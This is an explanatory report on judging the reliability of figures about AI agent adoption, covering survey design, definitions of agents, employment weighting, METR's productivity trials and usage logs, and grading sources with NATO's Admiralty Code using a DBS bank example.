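# Grading the Reliability of Claims About AI Agent Deployment

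## What is claimed about AI agents, and who claims it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps with software tools to finish a task, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can open an invoice, check it against the purchase order and send it on for payment. Companies began to sell agents widely in 2025, and many figures have since appeared on how many organisations use them and with what results. Lorica (2026) points out in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that most of the published results come from vendors or from the companies that run the agents. Managers, investors and governments still use these figures to plan, so it matters how reliable each one is.

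In September 2026, 71% of respondents said that fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production, according to *AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026). Between 21 September and 4 October, 24.6% of all US businesses reported using AI of any kind, a Census Bureau figure that a healthcare consultant republishes in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills), also from that autumn, reports that 79% of 2,005 executives told Genpact, a business-services company, that their organisations had agents in production.

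An agent is a kind of AI, so the share of businesses with agents cannot exceed the share with any AI, yet the 79% reported for agents is more than three times the 24.6% reported for any AI. The figures could differ this much without anyone having lied, because the Census Bureau counts employers of every size, including those with one employee, while Genpact asked executives and Mills writes mainly about large companies. The 71% is about individual agents, not firms.

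### Agents, pilots and production

Much of the difficulty in grading these claims comes from differing definitions of "agent". Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, use the word only for systems that combine an AI model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Software companies use it more broadly. Tim Sanders of G2, a software-review company, told the trade publication CIO Dive that agents range from chatbots and copilots (assistants inside other software) at the weak end to teams of cooperating agents at the strong end. Companies also disagree on whether a person must approve what the agent does. According to Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, the marketing-software company Klaviyo includes human approval in its definition, while Amazon's guide excludes it.

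Some vendors use this looseness to sell ordinary software as agents, a practice called "agent washing". The four questions in Rijo's title are the consultant Shelly Palmer's test for catching it. Gartner, which sells technology research and advice, estimated in 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies offering agents were "real". CIO Dive reported the number without Gartner's criterion, so it is hard to interpret. The effect on surveys is clearer. A manager who has bought a rebranded chatbot will honestly answer that her company has an agent. Elena Christopher, the lead author of Genpact's report, told Mills that its "agents in production" could include chatbots and copilots, so the 79% may include many systems that only answer questions.

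A pilot is a trial, usually with a limited group of users. An agent is in production when an organisation uses it in its real operations. Deployment is vaguer. Pan and colleagues call a system "deployed" at either stage, and six of their twenty interview cases were pilots. Adoption means that an organisation or a worker uses a technology at all, and people usually state it as a share of a population. That share depends on what counts as use. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026, about twice the share that told the Census Bureau they were using AI.

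Nearly all such figures appear in grey literature, meaning the reports, surveys, white papers, working papers and company statements that organisations issue outside peer-reviewed and commercial publishing. The term is neutral and also covers official statistics and working papers by well-known economists. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), for example, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulates it as a working paper and states on the cover that it has not been peer reviewed.

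### Five kinds of claim

Genpact's 79% is a claim about how many organisations use agents. Checking it requires defining which organisations count, what an agent is, and how much use is enough. In Genpact's data, 27% of executives had agents only in isolated use cases, 32% had them across some functions, and 20% reported broad and consistent use. Depending on how much use counts, the same survey could have produced a headline of 79%, 52% or 20%. McKinsey's annual survey uses another threshold. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion are "scaling" agents, against 22% from smaller ones. Settling the question would require choosing organisations at random and checking each for a running agent. The closest thing to this is a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for Britain's Department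 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16% of businesses use AI and 7% of those use agentic AI, or about one business in a hundred, though the interviews took place in spring 2025.

The number of agents a company runs is a poor guide to how much work they do. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, Lorica writes. A rival that did the same job with one agent would rank far lower by agent count. Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology-services company Kyndryl, told Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, that her company spent a year counting agents but the count "wasn't telling me the true story". She also said she does not know how many workflows now involve agents. An executive at Salesforce could not give a number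 either. A claim about how much work agents do is easier to test when it counts tasks as a share of a total. Genpact, for example, says that roughly 40% of journal entries in one of its legal entities go through without manual intervention. An auditor could count those entries, although Genpact chose which entity to mention.

Records of what agents do can show how independently they act, including how many steps they take before a person steps in and what they may do without approval. Pan and colleagues asked people who build agents a similar question and found that 68% of deployed systems execute at most ten steps before human intervention. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's August survey, in which 56% of respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents said that they already let some changes to live systems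 through on automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. Because the question combines current practice with plans, nobody could check the answer against what agents do today. The figure was 75% in July, and a 19-point drop in a month looks too large for a change in practice. Shelved plans or a different set of respondents would explain it more easily.

Claims about savings and earnings are the hardest to establish because they depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the agent. Among the teams with deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, only 38.7% had compared their agent with an alternative such as older software or human staff. The rest may well have saved money, but they have no baseline to show it. Surveys of executives don't provide one either. Genpact's respondents reported that on average 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded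 over two years delivered the expected value, while in Gartner's survey 3% of organisations said they had met their productivity and savings goals (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*). The first figure counts initiatives and the second counts organisations, and both depend on how much people hoped for at the start.

AIUseCaseHub's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a catalogue of company case studies on a little-known website, covers 1,107 percentage improvements that vendors reported. Of these, 69.7% are multiples of five, compared with 20% of whole numbers in general. Honest rounding accounts for some of the excess, but many of the figures look more like estimates than measurements.

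The last kind of claim is a forecast. It cannot be true or false yet, but a careful forecaster words it so that it can be checked on a set date. Microsoft's forecast of more than 1.3 billion agents by 2028, which appears in ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?*, cannot be refuted by any count in 2028 because "agent" has no agreed meaning. Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 is easier to check. Its Japanese arm repeated the forecast in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). But press reports have changed the wording. CIO Dive wrote that the projects will "fail", and ITPro wrote of "current" projects and of "by 2027". If a company drops a working pilot because a better product has come out, that would count towards Gartner's version but not CIO Dive's.

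A forecast can be simple to check once its date arrives. Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the share of businesses that expected to use AI with the share that used it six months later. Just over 20% expected to use it in late 2025, and just over 21% reported using it by the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed writes. McKinsey's respondents were further off about jobs. The share who expected in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a year later that it had.

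### Who makes the claims

Developers, the companies that build the underlying AI models, have the best view of raw use because every request passes through their servers, but they mostly can't see what customers do with the results. High usage figures bring them customers and investors. Low figures can also help them when the subject is job losses or agents that act without permission.

Vendors build products on those models and sell them to organisations. They know who pays and how often people log in, and they choose which customers to write about. Sanders told CIO Dive that he has a hard time relying on their reliability statistics, because products that work well in the lab face messier conditions outside it. Some vendors are also their own customers, such as Salesforce, which runs its own operations on the agents it sells. Vendors can also benefit from publicising high failure rates,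 because the failure of earlier attempts helps to sell the remedy. Lorica cites the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment. His link leads to a post on Amazon's blog about the shared platform that Wood Mackenzie then built on Amazon's agent service.

Consultancies see their clients' projects from the inside, and their surveys show what executives are willing to report. They benefit most from finding wide use with poor results, because that makes a case for their advice. Genpact's findings fit this pattern closely (79% with agents in production, 9% with a completed overhaul of how they operate), and Genpact sponsors the webinar that *Newsweek* advertises at the top of Mills's article. This does not make the findings false, and McKinsey found much the same gap, with 37% of respondents attributing any operating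 profit to AI. But McKinsey also sells advice, so its agreement with Genpact is weaker support than agreement from a firm with the opposite motive would be.

Analyst firms such as Gartner sell research to both buyers and makers of technology, and hear from both. They also profit from being quoted, which gives them a reason to publish striking numbers, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Gartner produced the estimate of 130 "real" vendors and the forecast that 40% of projects will be cancelled. According to ITPro, it also forecasts that agents will resolve 80% of common customer-service issues within four years. Gartner says 22% of organisations have scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach.

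Government statisticians can survey ordinary businesses that consultancies wouldn't think to ask. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, drew on a Census Bureau sample of about 1.2 million businesses, of which some 117,000 replied. But government statisticians have almost no data on agents. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports the use of language models, image processing and robotics, but not agents. The statisticians gain nothing from a high or a low figure, but their ministries might. DSIT commissioned its survey to support a government plan for spreading AI through the economy, and low adoption is an argument for such a plan. Politics also affects the terms used. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found the bureau caught up in the September 2026 executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the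 US government's term for AI.

Academic groups can ask engineers detailed technical questions and publish their methods, but they depend on goodwill for access. Pan and colleagues began their interviews with teams in their own professional network and recruited survey respondents at events for people who build agents, which tilts the sample towards enthusiasts, as they acknowledge. Some of the team work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Academics benefit from publishable results, which gives them more reason to look for a surprising figure than for a high or a low one.

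Journalists rely on what people agree to tell them, and they like stories with a contrast. Lazzaro's interviewees are candid about failure, but she chose the companies from those that ranked highest for agentic AI in *Fortune*'s own survey. Ownership can matter too. CIO Dive discloses that a company with a controlling stake in its publisher has also invested in Omdia, an analyst firm that the article quotes. On forums, people who work with agents every day describe failures that a press release would probably leave out. But each sees only one workplace, often nobody can confirm that they work there, and complaints and boasts spread more widely than accounts of ordinary experience.

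### Why peer review cannot settle the matter

Peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper before publication, is the usual filter for research, but it is too slow for claims about AI agents. Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025, and their paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of a major machine-learning conference, which is fast by academic standards. Even so, the engineers they interviewed were building on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which have since been superseded. Over about the same year, the share of large organisations in McKinsey's survey that were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%. Reviewers also judge whether a method supports a conclusion but do not visit the companies, so they do not catch an executive's exaggeration. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as qualitative evidence and not as fixed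 estimates of how common anything is.

Ignoring grey literature would exclude the surveys by the Census Bureau, DSIT and Genpact, as well as the paper by Yotzov and colleagues. A few academic studies of last year's systems would remain. A manager who has to decide this winter whether to buy agents would then rely mainly on vendors' advertising.

The figures therefore need grading on both the reliability of the source, given its record, access to the facts and motives, and the likelihood that the particular statement is true, whoever made it. Intelligence officers who use NATO's Admiralty Code grade the two separately, because one can be high when the other is low. Genpact has a commercial interest in what its survey shows, yet Christopher's remark that chatbots may be among the agents is easy to believe, since it weakens her own company's headline. The ONS, which has no such interest, estimates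 that around 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees use AI. An article that gave this as the share with agents would be citing an excellent source for a false statement.

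## How adoption figures are made and why they disagree

Researchers produce an adoption figure by choosing a population, sampling people from it, asking them a question, weighting their answers and labeling the result. Careful researchers make these choices differently, and a single choice can double the figure.

### Whom the researchers ask

Most of the businesses the Census Bureau surveys are tiny. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees and 95% have fewer than fifty. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workforce. In the first months of 2026, 17% to 20% of all firms used AI, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250 employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A survey of only firms that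 size will give about twice the national figure, even with the same question and truthful answers.

Genpact surveyed larger companies. For *The Autonomous Enterprise Is Coming* (January 2026), it questioned 500 senior executives, all at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Its November survey, the source of the 79%, had 2,005 respondents. If they were a random sample, chance would move the result by only about two points either way. But a larger sample reduces only the errors that come from chance, and doesn't correct for the kinds of company that the researchers never approached.

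Statisticians guard against a lopsided sample by choosing respondents at random. The Census Bureau splits its random sample of businesses into groups of 200,000 and sends each group a questionnaire every 12 weeks. Gallup, a polling company, draws employees at random from a standing panel that it also recruits at random. But neither can make people answer, and Allen reports about 20,000 replies per Census survey in late 2025, or roughly one in ten of the businesses asked.

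A low response rate distorts the figure if AI users are more or less willing to reply than everyone else. Suppose that 300 out of 2,000 businesses use AI, a true rate of 15%. If a fifth of the users and a tenth of the others reply, the survey gets 60 replies from users and 170 from the rest, which gives a rate of 26%. If only a twentieth of the users reply, and still a tenth of the others, the rate is 8%. Gallup adjusts its sample to match the US population by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the web page where it keeps its workplace figures. That list doesn't include interest in technology, so if people who like AI are also more willing to fill in web surveys, Gallup's figure will still be somewhat high.

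McKinsey surveys people at all levels, but senior people make up most of its sample. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey received 1,719 replies from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Of the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs, 654 hold C-level posts and only 195 are individual contributors, meaning staff who manage nobody, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. Answers varied with rank, as 47% of middle managers and individual contributors reported a bad effect of AI on their work, such as stress or mental fatigue, against 31% of more senior respondents.

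Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, received 306 valid responses, and kept the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot. This suited their aim of learning how engineers build agents that reach real users, but it biases any comparison with alternatives towards agents. Of the practitioners who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. A team that tried an agent, found ordinary software better and switched back would have had no deployed agent to describe, so it would not be among the 86. All 47 questions were optional, and only 69 of the 86 named their industry and 53 answered the question about response times. The paper's error bars account for chance, but not for the effects of recruitment or skipped questions.

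| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses of every size, chosen at random | AI in any business function | 17% to 20% of businesses (December 2025 to May 2026) |
| Mills, on Genpact's survey | 2,005 executives in 17 industries | Agents in production, even in isolated use cases | 79% of executives |
| Gallup | US employees from a random panel | Using AI in their own job at least a few times a year | 53% of employees (August 2026) |
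| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones |
| Pan and colleagues | 306 people who build agents | Not applicable, since all of them build agents | No adoption rate |

### What counts as use

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the question to ask about AI use in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The measured rate immediately rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Most of that increase probably came from the new wording, not from businesses adopting AI that month.

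The new wording also changed the comparison between industries. Allen reports that the rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, while the rate for professional services such as law and accounting rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. Those increases mean that professional firms had about five times the manufacturers' rate under the old question and less than three times under the new one. Many manufacturers evidently used AI in the office but not on the production line.

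The St. Louis Fed economists had estimated in another way how much the old question missed. The European Union's statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. In those data, the share of firms that use AI at all is on average five times the share that use it in production. The economists applied that ratio to the American production figure of early 2025, about 7%, and estimated that 34% of firms used AI for any purpose. The new Census question produced a figure only half as high. The economists suspect that a list of named technologies helps respondents remember what they use better than one general question does, and they note that the Census Bureau found higher rates when it asked more detailed questions in special supplements. Bonney and colleagues analysed the latest supplement, in which 18% of firms said that they used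 AI in a business function, but 23% said that their workers used it in work tasks. Some employers evidently don't count what their staff do with a chatbot as the firm's use of AI.

How much use a researcher requires affects an adoption figure as much as what kind of use. In August 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. A writer can therefore use the same survey to make AI look widespread or marginal. Measuring hours gives a lower figure still. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code) for their jobs in May, and that workers spent 6.3% of all working hours using it. If users work average hours, they spend about a seventh of their working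 time with it.

Definitions differ more widely for agents. McKinsey told its respondents that an agent is a system built on a large AI model that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. Of its respondents at large organisations, 73% reported using agents, including organisations that were only experimenting. Genpact's figure is higher, at 79%, though it is supposed to cover only agents in production. Some companies may have moved agents into production between June and November. But a more likely explanation for most of the gap is that Genpact's respondents counted chatbots and copilots as agents, which its lead author admitted they may have done.

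McKinsey's 40% also depends on how it adds up the answers. A respondent counts as scaling agents if their organisation does so in at least one of the eleven functions McKinsey lists. The shares for individual functions are much lower. Of all respondents, 12% report scaling agents in IT, the highest figure, and 3% in manufacturing. A software supplier that read the 40% as the chance that a large company runs agents in its legal department, for example, would overestimate its market several times over.

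Changes in wording or scoring also make trends unreliable. McKinsey has changed its definition of AI use three times since 2017, so its long-run chart, which ends at 89%, joins answers to four different questions. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question on whether the employer has adopted AI, and it warns against comparing later results with earlier ones. Genpact reports that the share of companies in the top two tiers of its "AI maturity" index rose from 27% to 52% in a year, but Mills points out that Genpact added a new criterion to the index in the meantime. Part of the increase could come from that change.

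### Counting companies and counting workers

Even when everyone agrees on who uses AI, the adoption rate depends on whether the researcher counts firms or people. Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Ninety have 10 employees each, and 15% of those firms use AI. The other ten have 1,000 employees each, and 80% of those firms use AI.

A hypothetical economy has 100 firms, 90 with 10 employees each and 10 with 1,000 each. If 15% of the small firms and 80% of the large ones use AI, then 21.5% of all firms use it. Those firms employ 8,135 of the 10,900 workers, so about 75% of workers have an employer that uses AI. Statisticians call this second figure an employment-weighted rate, because each firm counts in proportion to its staff. A consultancy that interviewed only the large firms would report 80%. If half the people in each firm that uses AI use it themselves, about 37% of workers use it.

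All four figures are correct, but each measures something different. Now suppose a researcher surveys both kinds of firm, gets 36% of her replies from large firms, as in McKinsey's sample, and averages all the replies without weighting them. Her result, 38%, describes neither the firms in this economy nor its workers, and it would change if a few more large firms replied.

Weighting has a smaller effect in the real US economy. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Allen compares the 18%, which comes from a Census survey, with an estimate from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives. In that survey's November 2025 estimate, 78% of the workforce was at firms that use AI. Allen thinks a considerable part of the gap comes from the mix of firms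 in each survey, because 27% of the Atlanta respondents work at firms with 250 or more employees, compared with 2% of the Census respondents.

The 32% is weighted by employment, so it estimates the same quantity as the 78%. Weighting closes 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys, leaving 46. Some of that gap must come from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that businesses may have learned from the Census Bureau's narrow old question to report only substantial use. He adds that whoever fills in the Census form may not know what colleagues do with AI, although the 10% to 11% who answered "do not know" are too few to explain much of the gap. He also thinks executives may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. No one has yet measured how much each factor contributes. Until then, the share of American workers whose employer uses AI could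 be a third or three quarters, depending on which respondents a reader trusts.

The last step is to name the result, and errors can occur here even when the survey is sound. Gallup reports that 49% of US employees say their organisation has adopted AI tools to improve how it works. Further down, the same page gives this as "49% of U.S. organizations". Because Gallup samples employees, a company with 10,000 staff is a thousand times as likely to appear in its data as one with ten. The 49% is therefore close to an employment-weighted rate, and the share of organisations must be much lower, as the Census Bureau's 17% to 20% suggests. In the imaginary economy, the same mistake would turn 21.5% into 75%. Genpact similarly found that 79% of executives reported agents in production, but titled its press release *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026). If two executives from the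 same company took part, that company counts twice, and a reader who sees "enterprises" may well think of businesses in general.

### Asking people and timing them

All these surveys depend on what people say about themselves or their employers. Most people can remember whether they used an AI tool last week, but it is harder to say how much time it saved, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how good such guesses are in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

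Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude models from early 2025. The researchers divided the average time for tasks with AI allowed by the average for tasks without it and subtracted one, so a negative result means AI saved time.

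Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward they believed AI had saved them 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The measured times were also partly self-reported, since the programmers noted how long each task took. But people can record the minutes spent on one task more reliably than they can judge a tool's effect over several months, and the researchers could use screen recordings to check how the programmers worked. Uncertainty about the size of the slowdown matters more. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been close to zero. The gap between belief and result is more certain, because the programmers believed their tasks had taken 20% less time, and even the low end of the interval is a 2% increase.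 Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the slowdown to other kinds of work, since these projects were large and mature, had strict standards, and were already familiar to the programmers.

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. It enrolled 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, who completed more than 800 tasks. With AI the returning programmers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR calls the results unreliable. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The tasks on which AI helps most were therefore the least likely to be included.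 METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people. It believes that by early 2026 AI was speeding these programmers up, and by more than its data show, so it does not treat the 19% slowdown it measured in the first trial as a fact about current tools.

In a later METR survey, the size of the reported gain depended heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, many of them engineers and researchers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but when METR asked how much more valuable the work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher may use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a day, but if she would never have spent a day on it, she has not gained a day of useful work.

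METR found several reasons to think that even the lower numbers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, though they may have overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

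These studies concern time and value, so they bear more on claims about savings than on claims about adoption. An executive who tells Genpact that her company has agents in production may be using the word "agents" loosely, but she is reporting something that exists. When she estimates what share of her AI initiatives delivered the expected value, she is making the kind of judgement the programmers got wrong. The 49% from that question therefore deserves less trust than the 79%, although both come from the same people.

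### What usage logs can and cannot show

Logs do not depend on users' memory. An AI coding tool keeps a transcript of what the user typed and what the AI did, so a researcher can see whether anyone used the tool, for how long and on what. The transcript also shows whether the AI carried out several steps with tools or only answered a question, which surveys measure poorly.

METR (2026) tested whether such transcripts could replace expensive trials. One of its researchers collected 5,305 transcripts that seven colleagues had produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researcher counted every ten-minute window in which a person typed something as working time. An AI model then read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful result. Dividing that estimate by the working time gave time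 savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average.

METR treats these numbers as a rough upper limit on the real productivity gain, because the transcripts cover only part of people's work. People open a coding agent when they expect it to help, so the tasks they do by hand never appear. If someone works four times as fast with the agent for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings, the gain over the whole day is 2.5 times. Some of the work also exists only because AI made it quicker to do. One colleague judged that 3.5 of eight pieces of work in the sample would not have happened without AI.

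The time the work would have taken without AI is still a guess, even when a model estimates it. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's own, and most were higher. METR compared only 34 of them, and even close agreement would show only that the model guesses as people do, because nobody knows the true time. When the researcher asked several colleagues how much faster Claude Code had made them on a given day, every answer was lower than the figure from the logs. The programmers' own impressions were too optimistic in the 2025 trial, but here the log-based method was more optimistic, so figures from logs are not always more cautious than what people report.

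AI developers hold far larger logs than METR does. Anthropic has used its models to estimate time savings from its customers' conversations, and METR based its own calculation method on that work. According to METR, Anthropic found that its model's estimates of how long software tasks take had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 with the actual times (1 is perfect), while people's estimates reached 0.67. Savings based on such estimates may be roughly right on average over many conversations, but they are not reliable for any single one.

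The main weakness of a developer's logs as a measure of adoption is that they cover only its own product. They miss companies that use a rival's agents, and a company that uses both appears in two sets of logs, so adding the totals would count it twice. The logs also record customers as accounts, and one account may belong to a freelancer or to a software vendor that serves thousands of firms. Public records have similar gaps. METR reports that Claude Code is the author of about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, a major code-hosting site, but that figure leaves out agent-written code that programmers commit under their own names. Logs like these can show how much people use one product. Converting that into a share of companies requires knowing how many companies there are and which one each account belongs to, which takes a business register or a survey.

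## Rating the source and the information separately

Surveys and logs can produce figures that are wrong by a factor of two or more, and most readers can't repeat the survey or open the logs, so they have to judge how far to trust what they read. Intelligence officers face the same problem with informants' reports and intercepted messages, and many record their judgement using the Admiralty Code. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, developed the code during the Second World War. The US Army was using it by the early 1950s, and NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine includes it.

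### The two scales

An officer who uses the code gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information, such as B3. Each scale has six levels, and letters and numbers that share a row in this table are otherwise unrelated.

| Number | Credibility of the information | Letter | Reliability of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | A | Completely reliable |
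| 2 | Probably true | B | Usually reliable |
| 3 | Possibly true | C | Fairly reliable |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | D | Not usually reliable |
| 5 | Improbable | E | Unreliable |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | F | Reliability cannot be judged |

This wording comes from the US Army's field manual, as quoted by Samet (1975) in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. The manual calls the credibility scale "accuracy". NATO's 2016 version uses "completely credible" for 1 and "doubtful" for 4.

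The letter depends on the source's record. Samet describes it as an estimate of how often reports from that source turn out to be true. In NATO's 2003 standard, an A source is "tried and trusted", while an E source has "proved unworthy of any confidence". The number depends on how the information fits with what else the officer knows. Under the same standard, information gets a 1 if it comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject, and a 5 if it contradicts earlier reports or departs sharply from an established pattern.

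The number rates the claim itself, not how accurately the report repeats it. If a journalist correctly copies a company's false figure, the figure still deserves a low rating.

F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement. They sit at the bottom of the scales but are not worse than E and 5. An E source has a bad record, while a source that nobody has used before gets an F and may turn out to be excellent. Similarly, a 6 is for information so new that the officer has nothing to compare it with. Converting the letters into points from six down to one therefore scores an unknown research group below one with a bad record. Samet notes that F and 6 also let raters avoid difficult ratings.

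Officers following the manual rate the source and the information independently. Genpact, for example, might get a C as a source, with a C4 for its 79% headline and a C2 for its lead author's admission that some of those agents may be chatbots.

Often one person assigns a code and another reads it. An officer who knows the informant writes B3, and an analyst who sees only the B3 has to decide how much weight to give the report. The officer may assign the code carelessly, or the analyst may take "usually reliable" to mean 60% when the officer meant 90%. Companies that grade claims about AI will often divide the work in the same way, with an assistant who fills in a spreadsheet and a director who reads one column of it.

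### Grading a claim about a bank

Take, for example, the claim that 70 to 80 agents at DBS, a Singapore bank, help prepare credit memos, the documents in which bankers ask for approval to lend to a company. Lorica, who repeats the claim, links to Kurian's *Gemini at Work 2026* (2026), a post adapted from a keynote by the head of Google Cloud, which sells computing services and AI models. DBS is a Google Cloud customer. In Chaban's *The trust* (2026), an interview on Google Cloud's website, DBS's data chief, Nimish Panchmatia, mentions Google's Vertex AI as one of the platforms the bank uses.

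The claim is older than Google's post. The Business Times' *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*, based on a May 2026 interview with the bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, puts the number at "as many as 70 agents". By July, the technology magazine Computer Weekly had reported "roughly 70 to 80 agents" in an article that quotes Panchmatia.

On 19 August the bank announced that it was extending the system from a pilot with 150 staff to about 1,500, and this time the count was of tasks. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, specialised agents perform "more than 70 different tasks". The same count appears in The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit*, Faridi's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools To 1,500 Bankers* (2026) and the newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief.

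A grader could code these eight appearances as follows.

| Where it appears | What it counts | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The Business Times | As many as 70 agents | B3 |
| Computer Weekly | Roughly 70 to 80 agents | B3 |
| finews.asia, The Asian Banker and Faridi | More than 70 tasks | B2 |
| AI Pulse Daily Brief | More than 70 tasks | F2 |
| Kurian, as Lorica cites him | 70 to 80 agents | C3 |
| Lorica | 70 to 80 agents | B3 |

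The letters grade the source. The newspaper, the magazine and the trade press get a B because they have editors and access to the bank, but not an A because they depend on what the bank tells them. Google Cloud gets a C because it chooses which customers to feature and profits when they look successful. The daily newsletter gets an F from any reader who hasn't followed it long enough to know its record. Lorica gets a B because he links to his sources and tells readers to be sceptical of the numbers.

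Each number rates a statement, so a statement keeps the same number wherever it appears. "More than 70 tasks" is probably true. It comes from a detailed announcement, it fits what Tan described in May, and nothing contradicts it. "70 to 80 agents" is only possibly true, because the bank's announcement counts tasks. The two counts agree if each agent does about one task, but if some agents do ten, the bank might have far fewer than 70. Without a shared definition of "agent", even the bank's engineers might not agree on the count.

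None of the eight appearances gets a 1, because all of them probably trace back to DBS. If the bank had miscounted and the true number was 40, the newspaper, the magazine and the newsletters would still have printed the same figure, so their agreement is no evidence that the count is right. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when several reports look independent but repeat a single source.

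Google is the only one of the eight that might have seen the system directly. But Panchmatia told Chaban that DBS builds its software to switch between platforms and models, so Google may see only part of the system. The figure in Google's post also matches the one Computer Weekly had already printed. A matching count by the bank's regulator or an outside auditor would earn a 1.

The code's wording makes this mistake easy, because a newsletter is literally "another source". Samet asks whether "confirmed by other sources" always means more than "probably true", since several sources may confirm each other by repeating the same unlikely item. NATO's newer label for level 1, "completely credible", avoids that problem but drops the reminder to look for confirmation.

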